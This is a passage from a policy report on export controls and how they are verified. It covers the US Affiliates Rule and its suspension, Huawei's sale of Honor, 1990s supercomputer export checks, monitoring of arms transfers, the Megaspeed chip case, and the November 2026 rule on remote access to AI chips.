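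BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm that is not on the approved list. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about it. BIS made the promise in one sentence of the rule and did not explain it, so outsiders cannot judge whether BIS favoured MGX because the firm was low-risk.

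The rule on remote computing that followed in November 2026 kept a UAE exemption for approved entities and abolished a separate validated end-user authorisation for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The unlisted subsidiary

Blacklists raise the opposite problem, because a listed company wants to pass as an unlisted one. BIS's Entity List, which dates from 1997, names foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell them the goods specified in their entries, and officials generally apply a presumption of refusal. By the end of 2025 the list included more than 1,000 Chinese individuals and entities, according to Mondaq's *2025*, a review of sanctions and export controls involving China.

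Until September 2025, a BIS listing did not cover a company's legally distinct subsidiaries. It did cover branch offices, even those trading under another name, because they were legally part of the listed company. A newly incorporated subsidiary could buy whatever any other unlisted company in that country could buy, unless BIS listed it too.

A listed company that needed American test equipment could found a subsidiary, move its testing laboratory there and let the subsidiary order the equipment for its own use. Handing the equipment to the parent would be diversion, but if the subsidiary kept it and sent only the test results, the parent might get most of the benefit without receiving a controlled item. Exporters still had to investigate suspicious orders, but common ownership did not by itself prohibit a sale.

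BIS responded by repeatedly adding names to its list. It listed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and 68 of its affiliates in May 2019, then 46 more affiliates that August and another 38 a year later. But a company can register a new subsidiary much faster than a government committee can identify it, gather evidence and vote.

### Fifty per cent

BIS replaced this approach with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that a foreign company automatically falls under Entity List restrictions if listed companies together own at least 50 per cent of it, directly or through intermediate companies. The same test applies to owners on a separate list of military end users and to some owners under Treasury sanctions.

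A company restricted because of its owners then counts as a restricted owner itself. In the table, only A and B are on the Entity List. The last column shows the listed companies' economic interest, calculated by multiplying the stakes along each chain.

| Ownership | Restricted automatically? | Listed companies' economic interest |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 30 per cent of C, and B owns 20 per cent | Yes | 50 per cent |
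| C owns 50 per cent of D | Yes | 25 per cent |
| A owns 49 per cent of E and controls its board | No | 49 per cent |
| E owns all of F | No | 49 per cent |

National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of stakes of 30 and 20 per cent, which are added together. If listed companies A and B hold those stakes in C, C is restricted, even if A and B are rivals who never vote together. D is also restricted because C's whole 50 per cent stake in it counts, although A and B have only a 25 per cent economic interest in D. F is not restricted, although listed companies have an economic interest of nearly 50 per cent in it, because they own less than half of E, the company through which they hold that interest.

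If a subsidiary's owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to it. In BIS's example, one owner needs a licence for all controlled goods and faces a presumption of refusal, while the other has lighter terms. Their joint subsidiary gets the stricter terms even if the more restricted owner holds only 15 per cent.

Control of E's board does not trigger the automatic restriction, so a listed owner with 51 per cent could sell 2 per cent to a friendly investor, keep control of the board and free its subsidiary from the restriction. However, BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag, so the exporter must look into the risk that the goods will reach the listed company and may ship only if it finds no such risk. BIS can also list E itself if it has evidence against E.

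An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but does not know how much, must find out, use an applicable exception or apply for a licence. The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the exporter, much as the CFE Treaty put it on a state that claimed an exemption. An affiliate may ask the committee to exempt it. The rule does not cover American companies, even if a listed company owns half of them, but they remain responsible for what they export.

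### A rule suspended for rare earths

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. The United States and China reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the rule and China agreed to suspend restrictions on exports of rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics). BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended all the rule's changes from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

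The two governments later extended the truce, and BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule has not changed and will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Until then, the old standard applies, so a legally distinct subsidiary can again buy without its parent's restrictions.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that exporters must still resolve unknown ownership percentages during the suspension. This is doubtful, because BIS wrote that duty into a part of the regulations that the suspension covers. The older duty to investigate warning signs still applies.

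BIS had justified the rule by citing the danger that listed companies would obtain goods through their affiliates. The truce did not reduce that danger, so Washington evidently valued the supply of rare earths more than guarding against it. The suspension also gave listed companies more than a year to reorganise around a threshold they already knew.

### Huawei sells Honor

No ownership threshold can determine whether a sale is genuine. In November 2020, eighteen months after its own listing, Huawei sold its budget phone brand Honor to a new company in Shenzhen. The buyers included more than 30 of Honor's agents and dealers and a firm owned by the city government. Huawei said it would keep no shares and have no role in running the business. Within months Honor had supply agreements with American companies, including Qualcomm, whose chips Huawei could obtain only under licence.

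Honor was not on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule, with its 50 per cent ownership threshold, would not have covered it either if, as Huawei said, Huawei kept no stake after the sale. Honor had regained access to American technology by changing owners, while keeping much of the same staff and expertise. In August 2021, a group of Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to list Honor, arguing that Huawei had sold it to evade export controls.

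That motive is hard to dispute, since Huawei said the sale would help Honor survive a shortage of components. But a company under sanctions may have no better option than to sell a business it can no longer supply. Huawei lost Honor's future profits, and Honor went on to compete with it for the same customers. This is fairly good evidence that the two had separated. It does not rule out a private understanding about technology or a later repurchase, and the companies did not publish the terms of the sale.

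According to the Washington Post, officials on the Entity List committee split evenly in September 2021 over whether to list Honor. Those from Defense and Energy wanted to list it, and those from Commerce and State did not. Adding a company requires a majority, so the tie left Honor free to buy. If Honor had already been on the list, any one department could have kept it there on the same evidence, because removal requires a unanimous vote.

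Officials could have checked whether Huawei had a right to buy Honor back, whether Honor's managers still answered to Huawei, or whether technology was transferred at unusually low prices. They could also have compared the number of processors Honor bought with the number of phones it made. If Honor bought 60 million phone processors in a year and made 50 million phones, it would have to account for the other 10 million. That check would reveal chips passed to Huawei, but not engineering knowledge.

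### Names, shares or control

A list of names is the easiest test for exporters because they can search it in seconds. A listed company learns that it is restricted and can contest the decision, and officials need evidence about that particular company before they list it. But the government has to find each new affiliate, and until it does, the affiliate can keep buying, which weakens security.

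An ownership test closes that gap automatically, but exporters must do much of the investigating. Private companies in some countries do not disclose their shareholders, and the government's consolidated list would no longer name every restricted buyer. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* stresses that exporters are strictly liable, so an honest mistake about a customer's owners is still a violation. BIS replies that exporters should already be doing this research, because the Treasury has long applied the same 50 per cent threshold to its sanctions. Commercial databases can help, but they cannot reveal a shareholder whose name is in no public record.

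BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would avoid only 245 licence applications, about a quarter of the number it expected to result from removing three chip plants from the validated end-user programme. The estimate probably understates the rule's burden, because exporters who expect a refusal will often drop the customer instead of applying. Exporters also have to check the ownership of many customers who turn out to be unrestricted.

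China's commerce ministry condemned the Affiliates Rule as an abuse of export controls that stretched the idea of national security and disrupted supply chains. The complaint about supply chains had substance, because the rule restricted Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, regardless of what it had done with American goods. Nexperia belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The objection that the rule abused export controls is weaker, because China announced a similar test ten days after the American rule took effect. Under its Notice No. 61, officials would in principle refuse licences to subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by companies on China's own control lists.

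Under a test of control, regulators would ask who appoints the managers, who can veto decisions and who directs the goods. The test would cover a company whose 49 per cent owner controls its board, and it could clear a subsidiary whose listed owner had no say in its business. American officials appear to have reasoned this way about Nexperia. According to Dutch court papers, they told the Dutch government in 2025 that the company would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption.

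Control is hard to establish because the evidence lies in contracts and personal relationships that a seller seldom sees. Two exporters could study the same customer and reach opposite conclusions in good faith, and under strict liability one would be breaking the law. A lower ownership threshold, on which BIS invited comments, would be easier to apply. At 25 per cent it would cover E and F, but also many joint ventures in which a listed company is a passive investor.

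The best division of work is probably the one BIS adopted and then suspended, in which exporters add up ownership shares and officials, who can draw on intelligence reports, decide the cases that depend on control. It still relies on the committee to act when a listed owner holds only 49 per cent or sells its whole stake, and the committee could not agree on Honor.

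## Reporting a transfer and checking where the item went

Outsiders had little information for judging Huawei's sale of Honor. Arms treaties and some export rules reduce such uncertainty by requiring holders to report certain transfers. A few also provide for inspectors to look for the item afterwards.

### Three duties to report

A holder that must give notice before a transfer reveals what it plans to move and to whom. If the holder in the 100-unit example has to announce that 20 units are going to an exempt body, other parties can object while the units are still in its depot. But the notice describes only a plan, so it doesn't show whether the units arrived, and it leaves out the 20 replacements that the holder buys later. A planned transfer may also never happen. The US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to Lau, Frame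 and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but none had shipped by that month.

If the exempt body regularly reports its holdings, others can work out the total. When it reports its 20 units every year alongside the holder's 100, anyone can see that 120 exist. But a yearly report doesn't show what happens between reporting dates. The 20 units could spend ten months with the holder's own forces and return to the exempt body in time for the count.

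Notice of a change of use covers an item that stays where it is but gets a new user or purpose, such as a research tank that a regiment starts to train with. This notice would often be the most useful to other parties, but it is also the least reliable, because usually only the user knows when the use has changed, and a user who has broken the rules would have to report itself.

The regimes described so far combine these duties in different ways. The US rules for supercomputers, in the last row, required the most follow-up on each transfer.

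| Regime | Notice of a transfer | Regular report | Change of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | By the day of the move, for most heavy weapons leaving the conventional armed forces | Yearly | Notice only if the item changes organisation |
| Submarine fuel under paragraph 14 | When the state seeks an arrangement | Total quantity and composition | Safeguards resume if the fuel returns to peaceful use |
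| Schedule 1 chemicals | 30 days ahead, if the chemical goes abroad | Yearly | No notice, though a later declaration may show a shortage |
| US supercomputers from 1998 | Ten days ahead | One report for each export | Some licences required approval before the buyer passed a machine on |

Under the rules in the eCFR, exporters of fast computers to some countries must still report each shipment to the Bureau of Industry and Security by the end of the following month and give the end user's name and contact details. The bureau's November 2026 rule on AI chips adds monthly reports for US-owned recipients.

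### Supercomputers for civilian buyers

In the 1990s, the same model of high-performance computer could simulate nuclear explosions for a weapons laboratory or run a bank's accounts. US regulators measured the speed of these machines in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, whether an export needed a licence depended on the computer's speed, the buyer and which of four tiers the buyer's country was in. The table follows *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office), which audits the US government for Congress.

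| Tier | Countries | Licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and above 2,000 for buyers of military or weapons concern |
| 4 | Seven countries, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Almost all exports prohibited |

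Civilian buyers in tier 3 were therefore exempt recipients for machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and the exporter decided whether a buyer was civilian. GAO found that deciding this could be particularly hard in China, where it sometimes took information that only the US government had. The Commerce Department issued 395 licences for these computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

Exporters also had to keep records of who received each machine, but some records were of little use. One company listed a single reseller although it used several. Another gave the end use of several computers as "resale".

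In September 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, sent four machines worth $650,000 to an institute at Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories. It had no licence for the export, as Diamond reported in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (1997). The buyer had said it would use the machines to model water pollution from radioactive substances, and the company had checked that the institute was not on the government's list of denied parties. A second laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained a $7 million IBM system, reportedly through a European middleman. That system ran at 10,000 MTOPS, so even a civilian buyer in Russia would have needed a licence.

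Silicon Graphics said it did not know that Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. But according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, the Commerce Department had published a guide to Russian military sites for American exporters in 1995. The guide described Chelyabinsk's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and listed no civilian products. The company maintained that it had fully complied with the law. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

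Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced the purchases at a press conference in January 1997. A government with more reason to hide its machines would not have announced them, and the exporters' paperwork would have listed at least one as a tool for studying polluted water.

### Ten days' notice

Congress kept the civilian exemption but added two checks in a defence act of November 1997. An exporter had to notify Commerce before sending a civilian buyer in tier 3 any machine between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, State and Energy departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to visit every machine above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a tier 3 country, with or without a licence.

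Exporters sent 938 notices of proposed sales between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). The agencies let 828 of the sales go ahead without a licence, objected to 101 and sent nine notices back. Of the 101 licence applications that followed, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales too.

The notices let officials use information that exporters lacked. For example, the arms control agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications bodies because it believed they had close ties with the military. Nine of the 101 objections concerned buyers that had already received American machines without a licence. Four of the nine were in India, where officials objected mainly because of sanctions over the nuclear tests of May 1998, so these cases do not show that exporters had misjudged the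 buyers. The other five, four in China and one in Israel, are better evidence that doubtful buyers had passed as civilian.

Some exporters responded to an objection by withdrawing the application and sending a machine below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither notice nor licence. The buyer could then add processors or link several small machines. The four computers at Chelyabinsk-70 had a combined speed of more than 4,400 MTOPS, or about 1,100 each, and Silicon Graphics shipped upgrades for them in January 1997. When GAO asked, however, US agencies provided no evidence that countries of concern had raised the power of American machines in violation of the rules.

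### What the visits found

In the law's first year, exporters sent 390 machines to tier 3 countries, and officials completed visits to 104 of them.

| Destination | Machines exported | Machines visited |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China did not allow visits to 105 machines that arrived before its June 1998 arrangement with the Commerce Department. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement called for, which American rules did not yet require exporters to obtain. Outside China, officials saw about half of the machines.

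Commerce reported that all 104 visits were favourable. That total excluded an unfinished check that had found a likely diversion, in which a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

In the second year, exporters sent nearly 700 computers and officials made more than 240 visits, according to *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999) by the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security). China received 473 of the computers and allowed 46 visits. Across all countries, most visits were to banks, telecommunications companies, insurers and railways. Officials visited some of these buyers repeatedly because the law required a separate check on each computer.

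William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, complained that the duty to visit every machine let the host country choose which ones Americans saw, because officials could not get to them all and saw those the host made available. Suppose 10 of China's 473 machines had gone to forbidden users. If American officials had picked 46 at random, they would have had about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, but if China had picked the 46, it could have left out all ten.

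Visiting every machine was also becoming impractical because they were so common. By December 1999, some desktop workstations costing less than $5,000 exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and the government planned to raise the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS the next month.

On a visit, officials noted the machine's serial number and address, whether anyone had upgraded it, and who had remote access and why. They also considered whether security at the site looked too strict for a business. These checks could reveal that a machine had moved, but they were much less likely to reveal that it was doing different work in the same place, for example, if it ran a weapons simulation overnight and a bank's accounts in the morning.

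Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing, and that the visiting officials lacked the computer training to find out. Experts could have examined the machine's internal data, but that would have been expensive and intrusive. Licences could also require the buyer to accept short-notice inspections of its programs or remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials said they did neither, no longer reviewed computer logs, and regarded monitoring as ultimately the exporter's job.

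Visits have remained rare. The Arms Control Association reports that in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce made 428 visits for nearly 7,700 approved exports to countries of concern, and that the inspectors often did not know what conditions applied to the goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, the bureau selected 642 of 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit, or about one in 14,600. Most of those exports were probably ordinary goods, so officials must have checked a larger share of the sensitive ones.

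The bureau's follow-up is harder to excuse. Twenty-three of the 642 visits never took place. Staff left another 76 cases open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year, and in 13 they failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. Managers learned of these lapses from the auditors.

### Weapons sold to foreign governments

When the United States supplies weapons to another government, the recipient agrees to use them only for authorised purposes, keep them secure and not pass them to unauthorised bodies. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes how the Defense Department checks that recipients keep these promises. American officials posted abroad look at one or more US-supplied items each quarter in the course of other duties. For more sensitive items, such as night-vision devices and some missiles, they inspect the storage site and check serial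 numbers every year.

This system is better at finding missing weapons than at detecting misuse. In 2022 GAO found that the department had not designed its monitoring to identify use for unauthorised purposes. Two years later, officials were still preparing a study of the problem.

By February 2025 the department was tracking 158 possible violations. Foreign governments had reported 15 of these themselves, but those reports concerned losses, storage problems and modifications to the weapons, which are less embarrassing to admit than misuse. Officials learned of another 12 through the news or social media. This record gives little reason to rely on a holder to report that it has changed how it uses an item.

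In January 2023 officials looked into one of the incidents, in which a foreign government had moved US-supplied military vehicles from one of its units to another. The State Department, which investigates such incidents, reviewed the transfer agreements and decided within about two months that the move was not a violation but that the government should correct it. The matter was still unresolved in April 2025. In a separate case, a government may have used an aircraft for an unauthorised purpose. The State Department found no violation because the agreement had not clearly defined what the aircraft was for.

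Suspected and confirmed violations had few visible consequences. GAO selected 12 incidents in 12 countries and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while investigations of the incidents were open.

War makes serial-number checks much harder. By June 2023, American and Ukrainian officials had not properly inventoried $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in closely monitored weapons that the United States had sent to Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Noury (2025) reports from another audit that the Pentagon had records for 69 per cent of such items in Israel before the war in Gaza and 44 per cent in November 2024. Missing records are not evidence of diversion, but without them auditors cannot tell whether soldiers fired a missile or somebody sold it.

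### Megaspeed and the enforcement record on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed about $324 million in penalties for export violations of all kinds in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Restricted chips were still reaching China that September, and C4ADS (2026), a research group, traced some of them through purchases by universities and shipments via Southeast Asia.

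The most prominent suspect is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. US officials have been investigating it since 2024, and Singapore's police are doing so separately under local law. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

Megaspeed faces two kinds of allegation. One is that it smuggled Nvidia chips into China, which would be diversion. The other comes from an October 2025 New York Times investigation. According to Cherney's summary for Reuters, Megaspeed sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. US export rules seemed to permit such rentals at the time. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could test the smuggling allegation by looking for the chips, but would learn nothing about remote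 customers, because the chips would be where the company said they were.

In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list the next month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The government did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. For those 17 months, suppliers that did not know about Nvidia's decision could not learn of the concern from the Entity List. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that lawmakers and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the delay. Bessent also asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leaks.

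The listing also covered six other companies. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that these included a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed and a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, the bureau had to name subsidiaries one by one. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof of diversion.

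### What each check on an AI chip can show

In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring regular checks on exported chips. Under the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be a feature of the chip or its software, or a physical measure such as an audit at the buyer's site. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to put both this act and the AI OVERWATCH Act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them.

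The table shows what four kinds of check could establish about a chip if they worked as intended.

| Check | Presence | Owner | User | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number inventory | Yes, on the day | Only with purchase records | Who holds the chip, but not who logs in | No |
| Location signal from the chip | Yes, within a certain distance | No | No | No |
| Power and network data | Roughly, for a whole site | No | Sometimes the country that traffic goes to | Weak clues |
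| Customer records | No | No | Yes, if the names are genuine | Only what the customer declares |

Companies can already carry out inventories. In late 2024 Nvidia reportedly asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to confirm that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought (Fortune, 2025). Serial numbers prevent a customer from passing an inspection with someone else's servers, but the timing matters too. Rehman, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), objects that the bill provides for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, because a company that had lent its servers to a forbidden user nearby could get them back in time for an audit if it knew the date in advance.

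A location signal can work continuously. In one design, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the chip being contacted, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so an honest customer with a poor connection might fail the test. A smuggler would find it hard to pass, because a chip can't seem nearer than it is unless somebody has extracted its key or found a way to use the key from elsewhere. A chip that doesn't answer at all could be in China, in a storeroom or switched off.

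The industry has questioned whether such tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. But Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify the location of its chips, so it evidently considers some form of the check workable.

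Power data offer a cruder check on where chips are. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If a data centre had imported 10,000 and never drew more than 3 megawatts, many of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere else. The figures alone could not show which, and an operator could hide missing chips by running other equipment.

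Network data can give clues about who is using the chips. Training a large model produces heavy traffic between chips inside the building, while renting chips to remote customers also produces traffic into and out of the building. Steady traffic to China would be a reason to ask questions, but a customer can route its connection through a third country, and encryption hides what the traffic contains.

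Of the four checks, only customer records can identify the user. The November 2026 rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, but a shell company with a hired director may still look like any small start-up. Data centres also depend on customers to state their purpose, much as Silicon Graphics depended on a Russian institute's statement about water pollution.

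Comparing the records with the other data makes the records harder to falsify. Suppose power readings imply that 10,000 chips ran at full load for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, but the data centre billed customers for only 4.3 million. An inspector would know to ask who used the other 2.9 million, and the operator would have to answer, though it may have used them itself.

### Secret sites and managed access

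All of these checks require access to a site or its data, and a defence ministry has good reasons to refuse that access. The CFE Treaty's rules on challenge inspections allowed for such refusals.

Some governments have inspected imported items themselves and reported the results to the supplier. In the 1990s Britain, Germany and France did not let American officials visit supercomputers exported from the United States, but they inspected the machines and sent Washington the results. Since 2022 the US Defense Department has also let foreign forces in hostile areas count the American weapons they hold and report the figures. Self-inspection protects secrets and may be good enough between allies, but it gives a rival little more than the holder's word.

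Managed access is a compromise in which inspectors enter a site but the host limits what they can see. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out how this works in challenge inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and it may ask inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms instead of searching them all. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns another way. The IAEA's trial at Brazil's prototype submarine reactor had a similar aim.

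At a military data centre, managed access might allow inspectors to count the racks with the screens off, read serial numbers in a few randomly chosen rows and take one power reading for the whole site. A ministry could still object, because these figures would reveal how much computing power its forces have. If it agreed, other governments could check whether it was within a sublimit on the number of chips it holds, but not whether the chips met the terms of an exemption based on their use, because the host would have logged off the computers before the inspectors came in.

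## Limits on computing power: the US rule of November 2026

A cap on holdings doesn't limit how many AI chips a company can rent time on, because the company doesn't have to own or hold them. Since 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted some of this use by requiring a licence when a foreign data centre provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

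The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of the 24 countries listed in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea, but China is the main target. BIS fears that these companies could use rented chips to train and run models that help with weapons development or cyberattacks. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

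### From a chip order to a licence

The rule regulates the supply of hardware, so the first duties fall on whoever sells or ships it:

1. The supplier checks whether the goods are covered. Advanced AI chips, servers that contain them and related software and technology are covered, but high-bandwidth memory is not.
2. If the goods are going to a data centre outside the United States, the supplier asks the data centre about its customers and their owners.
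3. The supplier works out how much computing power the data centre provides, or will provide, to covered companies.
4. If the amount exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP and no exemption applies, the supplier must apply for a licence.
5. BIS decides each application case by case.

The duty depends on what the supplier knows, and in US export law "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions. If the data centre refuses to describe its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

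BIS did not convert the threshold into chips. The table uses estimates from the National Law Review.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A data centre could therefore provide a covered company with 757 H100s, or three of the newer racks, without a licence. This is small by the industry's standards. At 700 watts each, that many H100s draw about half a megawatt before cooling, whereas in its May 2025 guidance BIS had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts.

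### How the rule counts reassignment

The rule adds together a customer's chips in separate buildings if the buildings are "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the chips between them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator that has 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 more in Indonesia for a Chinese customer, and runs both sites as one system, is providing 15.8 million TPP.

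The same operator could disconnect the sites and run them separately. Each site would then provide 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold, but the customer would still have 1,000 chips. The customer could no longer easily run one large job across all of them. That loss matters for training a big model, but much less for answering users' questions with a finished one.

The rule also covers work that an intermediary does for a covered company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts computing power provided to a customer that trains models for a covered company, takes part in their training or supplies models to it. If a Thai start-up with no Chinese owners rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a covered company in Beijing, that computing power would count.

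Supplying models is a broad category, however. A French developer might rent 10,000 chips and sell access to its model to hundreds of companies, including a Chinese airline. Attributing all 10,000 chips to the airline would be excessive, but the rule does not specify how to divide them. A sensible method would count the airline's share of computing time, which the developer could estimate from its own records.

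A later change of use also needs authorisation. If a data centre buys chips for local banks and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a covered company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in the same racks. Whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, must obtain the licence, even if it took no part in the original import. The CFE Treaty did not cover this kind of reassignment, because it required notice only when a weapon moved to another organisation.

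A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that such a change would need one. Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", which could be a serious threat to a business that depends on regular deliveries of new chips.

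### What the rule leaves out

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos or products a user sees. WilmerHale quotes the definition, which covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has made.

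BIS exempts recommender systems on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. That may be true of the software, but the exemption has no sublimit, so a Chinese social media company could rent 50,000 H100s under it, 66 times the number that would otherwise need a licence. Katten also points out an apparent contradiction, because BIS says in one passage of its explanation that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. That would make the exemption nearly useless to them. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

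A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, would now need a licence to send its chips to Malaysia. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the supplier reports each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month.

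National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what these reports must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and each product's name, TPP, quantity and date of transaction. BIS could use the reports to keep a running total of the chips that American companies have in each country, but not to see who rents the chips afterwards.

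A data centre with an American parent is exempt only from the licence for the five countries. If Microsoft receives 5,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence, it still needs a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a covered company. It is less clear what happens if an American owner sells a Malaysian subsidiary to a local investor. The sale might not count as a transfer, because the subsidiary would still hold the same chips in the same building, but it would no longer have the American owner that justified the exemption.

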